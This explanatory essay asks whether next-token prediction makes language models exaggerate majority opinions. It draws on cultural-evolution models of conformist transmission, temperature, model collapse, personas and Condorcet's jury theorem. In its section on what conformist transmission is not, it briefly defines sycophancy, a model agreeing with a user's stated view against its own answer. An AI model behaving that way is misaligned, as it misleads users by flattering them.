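# Does better imitation of human text make language models more conformist, and is that an alignment problem?

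## What conformity means in people and in language models

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Its developers build it from an enormous collection of human writing, which contains popular opinions and popular mistakes. A model that predicts this writing well will reproduce some of both, but how much is less obvious. It could give popular answers about as often as people write them, or it could exaggerate their popularity by giving them more often. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how people pass on beliefs and habits by copying one another, have worked on the same question about humans since the 1980s. They have a precise name for the exaggerated case and simple formulas for its strength, but they have long disagreed about how to detect it.

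Some questions have no correct answer, such as whether milk should go into the cup before or after the tea. Suppose 70% of the people who have written about this say "after" and 30% say "before", and a newcomer with no opinion reads them all and then has to answer the question many times. If the newcomer wants to agree with a randomly chosen writer as often as possible, they should say "after" every time, and they will agree 70% of the time. If they want their answers to reflect the range of opinion accurately, they should say "after" only 70% of the time, which lowers the rate of agreement to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

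### Matching a majority and exaggerating it

*Frequency matching* means giving each answer exactly as often as it occurs in the source. *Conformist transmission* means copying the majority with a probability greater than the majority's share, so a conformist who has read the tea writers says "after" more than 70% of the time. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out this narrow sense of conformity in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, compare the two across generations. If 60% of a population behaves in a certain way and the young match frequencies, 60% of the young will behave that way too. Conformist learners might raise the figure to 65%, and the generation after them would raise it again. Frequency matching is neutral between conformity and anti-conformity,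 which means giving the majority answer less often than its share, though perhaps still more than half the time.

Boyd and Richerson also described how a copier who never sees the whole population could exaggerate its majority. *Model 5*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, goes through their derivation. Each learner meets three people drawn at random, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. A parameter D, from 0 to 1, sets how much extra weight the learner gives to whichever answer two of the three share. The variable p is the share of the population that says "after".

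| People in the trio who say "after" | Chance of meeting such a trio | Chance that the learner says "after" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1−p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1−p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1−p)³ | 0 |

To find the share p′ among the learners, multiply the two chances in each row and add the products. The terms without D come to p³ + 2p²(1−p) + p(1−p)², which is simply p. The terms with D come to D·p²(1−p) − D·p(1−p)², or D·p(1−p)(2p−1). Hence:

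p′ = p + D·p(1−p)(2p−1)

With D = 0, the share stays the same. With p = 0.7 and D = 1, the added term is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084, so 78.4% of the learners say "after". If each new generation learns from the last by the same rule, the share rises to 88%, then 96%, then above 99%. A minority share shrinks symmetrically, because 2p−1 is negative when p is below one half. With D = 1, the share stays the same only if it starts at 0, one half or 1.

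A learner with D = 1 always sides with the majority of the trio, but it says "after" only 78.4% of the time because some trios contain at least two people from the minority. This is less likely to happen in larger samples, so the majority of five randomly drawn people says "after" 84% of the time.

A second formula does without the sampling. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, model conformist learners by raising each share to a power and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. With the power written as k, the *conformity exponent*, the chance of giving the answer whose share is p is

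q = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ)

At k = 1, the power rule is frequency matching. At k = 2, the tea writers' odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so "after" gets 84.5%. At k = 1.5 it gets 78.1%, close to the result of the three-person rule at full strength. At k = 0.5 it gets 60.4%, which is anti-conformist even though "after" remains the more common answer. The power rule suits language models better than the three-person rule because it extends to any number of answers. For example, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5% at k = 2. Anyone who knows the shares in the source and in the output can also calculate k.

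A difference of a few percentage points matters because its effect accumulates over repeated rounds of learning. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, compared possible responses to a majority and found that only conformity makes a group uniform. When each learner's probability of adopting the more common behaviour exceeds that behaviour's share of the group, the majority grows every round until it includes almost everyone. Frequency matching pushes the group in neither direction, although in a small group chance alone can still eliminate a behaviour. Anti-conformity drives the group towards an even split. In milder cases of anti-conformity, people are still more likely to adopt a behaviour the more common it is, so an observer who knew only that people tend to follow majorities could not tell which of these outcomes to expect.

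### Tests on people

Theory gave reason to expect people to be conformist in this sense. Henrich and Boyd simulated populations in an environment that changed from time to time, where members inherited both how much they relied on copying others and how conformist they were. A conformist bias close to the maximum evolved whenever the probability that the environment stayed the same from one generation to the next was between 0.8 and 0.98. Individual trial and error had made the better behaviour somewhat more common, so a behaviour's being common was some evidence that it was better. Experiments disagree about whether real people behave this way.

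Efferson and colleagues asked 70 students in Zürich to choose repeatedly between a red and a blue "technology", one of which paid more on average (about 38 points a turn against 30, with a lot of random variation). Thirty of the students saw their own payoffs. The other forty saw no payoffs until the end, only how a group of five informed players had just chosen, for instance three red and two blue. The experimenters therefore controlled everything the copiers knew, as the definition requires. Afterwards 28 of the forty said they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices were consistent with this, with a best-fitting D of 0.38. At that value, a 60% majority attracts about 75% of choices and an 80% majority about 88%. The remaining twelve hardly responded to the counts. The strongest conformists earned the most, because the informed players were learning which colour paid better.

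A field experiment at Edinburgh Zoo had a different result. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited visitors to answer questions such as "What do scientists do?" on cards, in writing or in drawing, for a chance of a small prize. Sixteen earlier cards hung above the desk, and the experimenters varied how many of them were written. When none were, 35% of the usable new cards were written. The figure rose to 61%, 69%, 78% and 93% when a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the displayed cards were written. Claidière and colleagues use "conformity" for any positive response to frequency and "hyper-conformity" for what this report calls conformist transmission. They found clear conformity in this broad sense but no hyper-conformity. The relation was close to a straight line, and its slight curve was in the opposite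 direction to the one hyper-conformity predicts.

These figures also show that a preference for one answer can look like conformity. When three quarters of the display was writing, 78% of visitors wrote, slightly more than the displayed share, which on its own might suggest mild conformist transmission. But 61% still wrote when three quarters of the display was drawings, because visitors liked writing better. Claidière and colleagues calculate that if each session's display came from the previous session's cards, writing would climb from nothing to roughly 80% with no conformist bias. A preference can therefore push an answer well above its share in the source, and only a test in which that answer is in the minority will reveal the preference.

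*The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) gives the highest estimates. Participants picked the longest of several lines, saw the real choices of the others in the room, and picked again. The study fitted an S-shaped curve to show how each person's chance of choosing an option changed with its popularity, and classed the person as conformist if the curve was steep enough. By this measure, 97% of the 74 participants were conformist when the number of lines varied from two to six. In a separate experiment with only two lines, 91% were conformist, or 85% without a correction for random answers that the software had mixed in.

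People can respond steeply to the size of a majority without exaggerating it. With two lines on the screen, an 80% majority gave a participant a 59% chance of switching to its choice, well short of 80%. Participants had already looked at the lines themselves and often had good reason to keep their original choice. But the experiment does show that the number of options matters a great deal. With six lines, the same 80% majority made switching practically certain (99.95%). That makes sense, because an 80% majority is much stronger evidence when chance alone would give each option 17% of the choices rather than 50%. Most questions that people ask a language model have more than two possible answers.

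### Does an S-shaped curve prove conformity?

On a graph of the chance of adopting a behaviour against its share in the population, frequency matching gives a straight diagonal. Conformist transmission gives an S-shaped curve, which is below the diagonal when the behaviour is rare and above it when the behaviour is common. Researchers cannot question animals, so they have often inferred conformity from the S-shaped curve. In one well-known study, wild great tits learned to slide open a puzzle box to the left or to the right, and they adopted the locally common direction disproportionately often.

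Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) challenged this inference with a simulation in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*. They gave 100 simulated individuals one of two behaviours at random, let them copy one another under ten rules, and checked whether a straight line or an S-shaped curve fitted the pooled results better. Two rules without a conformist bias produced an S-shaped curve. Under one, individuals always copied the behaviour they liked and only sometimes copied the alternative. Under the other, everybody copied at random from the same five individuals. A group of five is more likely than a group of a hundred to be unevenly split by chance, so the behaviour most common among the five spread faster than its share in the whole population would suggest.

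Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reran the code and found that the preference result depended on the populations' starting shares. Every simulated population had started at about 50/50, and the preferred behaviour then nearly always became more common. Data points with behaviour A's share above one half therefore came almost entirely from runs in which individuals preferred A, and those below one half from runs in which they preferred B. Each set of runs gave a straight line, one steep and one shallow, and pooling them produced a curve that resembled an S. The S disappeared when they varied the starting shares. The result about a small circle of models held up, but only with a population of no more than 100 and no more than five models, conditions they thought a competent field researcher would notice.

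In *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) pointed out that real studies do pool data from different groups, that many begin after most animals have already acquired one habit or the other, and that small groups with a few leaders are not unusual. They also argued that the great tit data could have produced an S-shaped curve even without conformity. In an *Author Correction* (2019), they withdrew this last argument because they had misread a threshold in the simulations of Smaldino and colleagues.

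Smaldino and colleagues have the stronger argument on the preference rule, since an S-shaped curve made by joining two lines is weak evidence about any single population. The broader warning still holds. Every false positive in this exchange arose because the analyst compared the copiers' behaviour with shares other than the ones they were responding to, or overlooked a preference for one option. An analyst therefore needs to establish the frequencies in the copiers' actual source before calling them conformist, which is hard to do for a language model, though it was easy in the Zürich laboratory.

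### Language models as copiers

The source here is the training text, which developers cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In *next-token prediction*, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each point in the text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. A model that has had no other training is a *base model*. It does little except continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

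*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model is trained to imitate example answers. In *preference optimisation*, developers train the model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for them, rate higher. Reinforcement learning is the broader technique of scoring the model's answers and making the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Only the base model is trained to imitate human text at large. Because each later stage has a different target, post-training can considerably change the model's probabilities for the same question about tea.

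To produce text, the software adjusts the model's probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, then draws each token at random according to the result. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the software favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do, so temperature is a kind of conformity exponent that the operator sets. At 0, it always takes the most likely token. A model whose probabilities match the tea writers, 70 to 30, will still answer "after" every time at that setting. Anyone reporting that a model is conformist therefore has to specify the temperature or read the probabilities directly.

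Suppose a researcher does this properly and finds that a model gives "after" a probability of 85%, compared with 70% in an opinion poll. The model learned from its training text, not from the poll, so the text is the right baseline for measuring conformity. If 85% of the text uses "after", the model is matching frequencies. If 95% does, the model understates the majority and is anti-conformist, with an exponent of about 0.6. Comparing the model with the poll instead would make it look conformist, with an exponent of about 2.

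Some studies summarise such gaps with the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. It shows the size of a gap but not its direction. If the majority is 70% in the source, for example, outputs of 84% and 53% are almost equally far from it, although the first exaggerates the majority and the second nearly eliminates it.

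The *textual majority* is the most common answer in the training text, and it can differ from what most people think. Biologists who study animal copying faced a version of this problem when deciding whether to count individuals or performances. Morgan and colleagues show that if 26% of a population performs a behaviour three times as often as everyone else performs the alternative, that 26% accounts for 51% of the performances. Text is also a record of performances, so a minority that posts constantly can be the textual majority, while people who hold the ordinary view and never write it down don't appear in it. Developers further change the counts when they filter the collection, delete duplicates and give some sources extra weight.

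Experts are a third population. Doctors attribute most stomach ulcers to a bacterium or to certain painkillers. If old magazine articles and casual remarks blaming stress outnumbered the medical literature, stress would be the majority view in text, regardless of what most doctors or most of the public believed. A model's answers can match any one of these majorities and not the others, so the claim that a model follows the majority is unclear unless it specifies which one.

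### What conformist transmission is not

Several other habits of language models go by the name of conformity or turn up beside it, and they need separate tests.

*Social conformity* means changing an answer because others in the conversation give a different one. The standard example is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a participant judged the length of lines after a group of confederates had unanimously given a wrong answer. Asch compared these answers with those people gave alone, when they made almost no errors. This comparison measures social pressure well, but it doesn't settle whether there is conformist transmission. Efferson and colleagues plotted one set of Asch's results against the size of the majority and found that participants joined the majority at a rate below its share of the group. They did not conclude that participants were anti-conformist, because the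 participants' own eyesight gave them a reason to disagree with the majority. The equivalent in a language model would be an assistant that answers "after" when asked alone and "before" once five other participants in a chat have said "before". This comparison doesn't involve how often each answer appears in the training text.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user. For example, a user writes that milk obviously goes in first, and the model agrees, though it would otherwise have said "after". A sycophantic model follows one person, whose view may be rare, so it can easily contradict the majority view in human text.

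Loss of variety is easy to confuse with conformist transmission because strong conformism reduces variety, but a model can lose variety without conforming. For example, a model that names nearly every heroine in its stories Elara has undergone *mode collapse*, the concentration of answers on one or a few options when many are valid. It has not followed a majority, since hardly any human novelist uses the name. The related term *knowledge collapse* refers to society rather than a single model. It means that the range of ideas in circulation narrows over time because people rely on AI systems that favour the common ones.

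Finally, a model can repeat falsehoods without exaggerating the majority view. If 70% of writers on some question repeat a misconception, a model that matches frequencies perfectly will be wrong 70% of the time. An *imitative falsehood* is a false answer that the training objective rewards because people often write it. If the 70% are right, a conformist model will be wrong less often than the people it learned from.

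## What the training objective implies

Training adjusts a base model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty over the whole text is the *cross-entropy loss*, which training makes as small as possible.

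### The best predictor matches frequencies

Suppose that "after" and "before" are single tokens and that 70% of the tea writers say "after". A model that gives "after" the probability q has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1−q)

The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1−q), which is zero only when q = 0.7.

| Probability the model gives to "after" | Average loss (natural logarithms) |
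|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 84.5% | 0.677 |
| 99% | 1.389 |
| 100% | infinite |

A model that always answers "after" has the best chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen writer, but its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to what the other 30% of writers say.

The result holds for any shares and any number of answers. The loss is the *entropy* of the text plus the KL divergence between the text's shares and the model's. The entropy measures how much the writers disagree, and no model can reduce it. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of shares are identical, so exaggerating or understating a majority increases the loss. The calculation applies separately to every context, so an ideal predictor has the right frequencies for each question and, once the token probabilities are multiplied along the sequence, for each complete answer. At a temperature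 of 1, such a model matches the text's frequencies, so its conformity exponent is 1, however good it is at prediction.

How the disagreement is spread among the writers doesn't affect the ideal model. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if many people contribute equally to the text, the ideal model's probabilities are the plain average of theirs. Seventy writers who always say "after" and thirty who never do would produce the same model as a hundred writers who each say it 70% of the time.

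No real model is ideal, but there is reason to expect base models to come close in this respect. Suppose that when a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making the model slightly less confident on all such questions would lower its loss, and the change is simple enough that training should already have made it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is *calibrated* (right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident) exactly when no such correction would help. They assume, plausibly, that training finds the easy corrections.

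Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with between 0.5 and 72 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each question they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. This is some evidence against the idea that scale alone makes a base model exaggerate its favourite answer. The evidence is indirect because the experiments compared confidence with correctness rather than with shares of opinion. Calibration is also an average over questions, so overstatement on some can cancel understatement on others. The result also depended on the model being able to predict its own answer before it started writing. Base models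 that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but too few of the 50 samples gave it.

### Temperature is a conformity exponent

A frequency-matching model can still produce conformist output if the temperature is below 1. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, a formula that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out. This is the power rule for conformist copying, with

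k = 1/T

For the tea writers, the settings work out as follows.

| Temperature | Exponent k | Share of answers that are "after" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 74.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84.5% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 96.7% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

The equivalence allows a rough comparison with people. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, tested whether the names of the 265 popes follow the power rule, with an allowance for new names. They could run the test at 222 points in the sequence, of which 83 were consistent with frequency matching and 139 were more conformist. Exponents of 1.43 to 2 fit the early centuries, equivalent to language model temperatures of 0.7 to 0.5. Exponents of 1.11 and 1.25 fit the more recent ones, equivalent to temperatures of 0.9 and 0.8.

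*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that changing the temperature keeps a model's answers in the same order and adds none to which the model gave zero probability. If a model ranks the second and third most popular answers in the wrong order, an operator can find a temperature that gives the right amount of variety, but the answers' shares will still be wrong.

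The formula k = 1/T is exact for a choice made in a single token, such as a yes or no, or a letter in a multiple-choice test. Most answers are longer, and the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from raising the probabilities of complete answers to the power k. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the two methods agree only on the last token, because no tokens follow it.

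The difference can reverse a majority. Suppose everyone who says "before" uses the same sentence, which makes up 30% of the text, while those who say "after" use seven different sentences that make up 10% each. Squaring the shares of whole sentences gives 0.09 for "before" and 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 for "after", so the majority answer falls from 70% to about 44%. When a temperature of 0.5 is applied token by token instead, the result depends on how the sentences begin. If every sentence opens with "After" or "Before", the first token determines the answer and "after" gets 84.5%, as in the table. If all eight sentences open with different words, the first token determines the whole sentence, and "after" again gets only 44%. The same setting can therefore exaggerate the majority answer or suppress it, depending on how varied the majority's wording is and how early in the sentence the answer comes.

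Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, observed something similar when models solved mathematics and physics problems. They sharpened the probabilities of complete solutions with an exponent of 4, sampled several solutions and took the most common final answer. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, this gave worse results than the same vote without sharpening, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In their account, a correct answer is often reached by several different lines of reasoning, each only moderately likely, and sharpening favours the single likeliest line, even if it leads to a wrong answer.

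### Training on the output

Conformity makes a population uniform only if each generation learns from the one before. Language models do this to the extent that their output ends up in later models' training text. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous model's answers and matches their frequencies perfectly. At a temperature of 0.5, the tea majority rises from 70% to 84.5% in the first round, 96.7% in the second and 99.9% in the third. Two rounds at a temperature of 0.5 have the same effect as one round at 0.25, because the exponents multiply.

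A training set made entirely of model output is an extreme case. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of how models deteriorate when developers retrain them on their own output, describes each round's training set as a mixture of human text and the latest model's output. If the mixture is half and half and the temperature is still 0.5, the share of "after" settles at about 83% in the training text and about 96% in the output, instead of reaching 100%. The human text limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. It is uncertain how much this happens in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that predictions of severe collapse depend on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training.

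### Better predictors work out who is writing

A predictor can reduce its loss further by distinguishing between groups of writers. Suppose that 80% of the text on some subject comes from lay writers, 70% of whom state a misconception, and 20% comes from experts, 5% of whom do. The misconception then appears in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57% of the text. A weak model that cannot distinguish the groups minimises its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 57% everywhere. A strong model identifies the group from vocabulary, punctuation or the type of website, and gives the misconception a probability of 70% in lay text and 5% in expert text.

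| | Misconception in lay contexts | Misconception in expert contexts | Across all the text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 57% | 57% | 57% | 0.683 |
| Strong model | 70% | 5% | 57% | 0.528 |

The strong model predicts much better than the weak one, but over the text as a whole it repeats the misconception exactly as often. It does so more often than the weak model when the prompt resembles a lay forum post, and far less often when the prompt resembles a journal article. Larger models are usually better predictors, so scale can raise or lower the rate of falsehood, depending on the prompts in the test.

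Many prompts leave it unclear whether the writer is a lay person or an expert. If a formal phrasing is three times as common among experts as among lay writers, it lowers the odds that the writer is a lay person from 4:1 to 4:3. The ideal probability of the misconception is then 4/7 × 70% + 3/7 × 5%, or about 42%. Temperature acts on the resulting probability. At a temperature of 0, the weak model produces the misconception every time, while the strong model always produces it in lay contexts and never in expert ones.

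A researcher could also easily mistake good prediction for conformity in this example. In lay contexts the strong model gives the misconception 70% of the time, compared with 57% in the text as a whole. Putting these two figures into the power rule gives an exponent of about 3, which would count as strong conformist transmission in human experiments, even though the model is matching frequencies perfectly. As in the dispute over S-shaped curves, the false positive comes from comparing against the wrong shares. For a language model, the right baseline is an answer's share in text that resembles the prompt, which is much harder to count than its share in the whole collection.

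In his essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person's text can be harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that sees the product first must factorise it to predict the primes. Similarly, someone who can predict a person's mistakes is not necessarily as prone to mistakes as that person, just as an actor can convincingly play someone who makes mistakes without being equally prone to them.

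Readers who commented on the essay mostly accepted that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human ability. Some objected that we can't infer much from the difficulty of a task about the inner workings of a model that only partly succeeds at it, or about how far a particular system will get. The argument about conformity depends only on what the objective rewards. A model can contain accurate information about a subject and still repeat a popular misconception, because in a lay context the misconception is the likely continuation. More knowledge does not remove the incentive to repeat the misconception, but it does make it possible to get the truth from the same model by changing the context.

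### Personas and truthfulness

There is evidence that models group writers this way. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable sources share features such as a formal style. They suggest that a model therefore learns to represent a truthful *persona*, a type of writer, and infers from the prompt whether that type is present. They tested Alpaca, an early assistant model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a misconception. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity while it processed a question could predict better than chance, though not reliably, whether the model's answer would be true.

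They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered this to 10%. The training answers can't have taught the model the facts it needed for the test, so fine-tuning probably changed which of its existing answers it gave. Part of the improvement may come from learning to say "no" more often, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often correct. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, though fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

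An experiment with arithmetic shows that such inference works only if authors who are truthful about some things tend to be truthful about others. Joshi and colleagues invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning, and trained small models on equations labelled with their authors. In one version, some authors were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. A model trained on these equations correctly predicted that a truthful author would also be truthful about an operator it had never seen that author use. In the other version, each author whose equations covered every operator was truthful about some and not others. The model then gave false answers even when answering as an author who had been truthful about everything so far. Real text resembles the first version to the extent that people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others.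 But a model can't use this pattern to detect a mistake that experts and lay writers share.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, extend the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a base model learns to simulate many kinds of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. The training examples contained nothing about states, but they were evidence about what sort of person was answering, and the model's other answers changed to fit that person.

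On this view, whether an assistant follows the majority depends partly on which group the majority is drawn from. An assistant that resembles a careful professional should reproduce professionals' common opinions, including their shared mistakes, even when the user writes informally. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They attribute some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to limits of the underlying model rather than to the character. Post-training can also change the exponent directly by concentrating probability on answers that raters prefer. The frequency-matching result does not rule this out, because it concerns only training to predict text.

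### Where real models fall short of the ideal

An ideal predictor has unlimited capacity and enough examples of everything. A real model has neither, and its predictions are worst for rare facts. Suppose that 90% of the towns in a region hold their market on Saturday, and that the text mentions each town's market day only once or twice. A model that hasn't retained the individual days does best by giving Saturday a probability of 90% for every town. Its predictions still match the frequencies across the region. But for a town with a Tuesday market, the model favors Saturday even though the text only ever gave Tuesday, and at a temperature of 0 it will answer Saturday for every town.

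Models can also fail to use a decisive clue in the prompt when a more common association points elsewhere. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein may still pick Einstein, because text about relativity so often mentions him. Across 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, eight versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5% to 37% when they had only the names to choose between. In many of these cases, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. These are assistants rather than base models, so the errors are not purely a product of next-token prediction. But the assistants seem to have the information and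 partly fall back on overall frequencies, like an incomplete version of the strong model in the lay and expert example.

Limited capacity can also make a model spread probability more evenly than its source text does. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. To measure how much probability the models misplaced through inaccuracy alone, Krestnikov also trained some on a similar collection that contained no false rule. The smallest of these, with 3.5 million parameters, gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers that appeared nowhere in its training text. At 86 million parameters, that share was almost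 zero.

In the main experiment, the largest of these models assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were random. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct one got between 44% and 49%, and nearly 50% when the two were equally long. The 59% departs from frequency matching, but it cannot be conformity, because neither solution was in the majority. It is closer to the Edinburgh visitors' preference for writing over drawing. Krestnikov suspected that random errors get less probability because they are harder to compress into a rule, but two experiments designed to confirm this failed to do so. In most of the tests, consistent falsehoods received no such penalty, and popular misconceptions, such as blaming ulcers on stress, are usually consistent.

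The most direct evidence against exact frequency matching comes from three families of open models whose training text is public. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took fragments of three to five tokens from that text and compared the next few tokens with the models' continuations. Their measure estimates the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after accounting for variety among the fragments. With plain sampling from the models' own probabilities, this number was 12% lower than in the text for OLMo and about 8% lower for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Always choosing the most likely token lowered it by 31% to 35%.

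So these models produce less varied text than their human sources even before anyone lowers the temperature, which an ideal predictor would not do. The measure doesn't show which continuations gained probability. A model that drops the rarest phrasings and makes every other phrasing slightly more likely would score lower without specifically favouring majority opinions. To establish conformist transmission, researchers would have to compare the shares of specific answers in the human text with the probabilities the model gives them in matching contexts.

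Even a model that passed such a test could misrepresent what people believe, because the training objective covers only text. If 10% of people wrote 53% of the text on a subject, a perfect predictor would give their view 53% of the time, and at a temperature of 0 it would always give their view.

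## When the majority answer is true

A language model that exaggerates the majority answer in the text it imitates becomes more accurate when the majority is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The classic answer to how often majorities are right is Condorcet's jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. The voters must be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and each must be right more than half the time. The majority is then more likely to be right than a typical voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

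For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, j) · pʲ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

over every j greater than n/2, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
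| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, about 61 are right on average. That number typically varies by about 5, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority. Copying the majority would therefore give the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 60% for copying a randomly chosen voter. Morgan and colleagues give the same two conditions for when copying the majority is a good strategy in cultural evolution. At 40% accuracy, the majority is wrong 98% of the time, and larger groups are wrong even more often.

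Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the truth is the last influence they all share. In a courtroom, the last shared influence is usually the evidence. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of trials and convinces nearly everyone who sees it, even a jury of a million will be wrong in about 10% of trials.

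Weaker dependence between voters also reduces the value of extra votes. If every pair of voters has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the average of n votes is only as informative as n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

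In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the two conditions are fundamentally in tension. Suppose we try to restore independence by considering the trials with misleading evidence separately. The jurors' remaining differences in those trials may well be independent, but each juror is now more likely to be wrong than right, so the other condition fails.

### Models that outperform their sources

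A language model trained on many people's text can combine their judgments, as a jury does. Zhang and colleagues define *transcendence* as a model outperforming every person who produced its training data. They prove that imitation alone can't achieve this if everyone contributes equally on every question, because the ideal model averages their probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best person's.

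Lowering the temperature can change the result. Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move and two possible blunders:

| | Good move | First blunder | Second blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Second player | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 30% |

At a temperature of 1, a model trained on both players finds the good move 40% of the time, as often as they do. At a temperature of 0, it finds the good move every time, because the players make the same good move but different blunders. A model trained on only one of them would blunder every time at a temperature of 0.

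Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for specialists. If ten people each know a different one of ten subjects perfectly and guess among four options in the others, each scores 32.5% overall. In their average, the right answer gets 32.5% on every question and each wrong answer gets 22.5%, so a model that matches this average scores 100% at a temperature of 0. The right answer never has an absolute majority, but with more than two options it only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

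To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for one model and up to 1300 or 1500 for others. The models learned to predict the written record of each game and were never given the rules, the players' ratings or the board position. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and it lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

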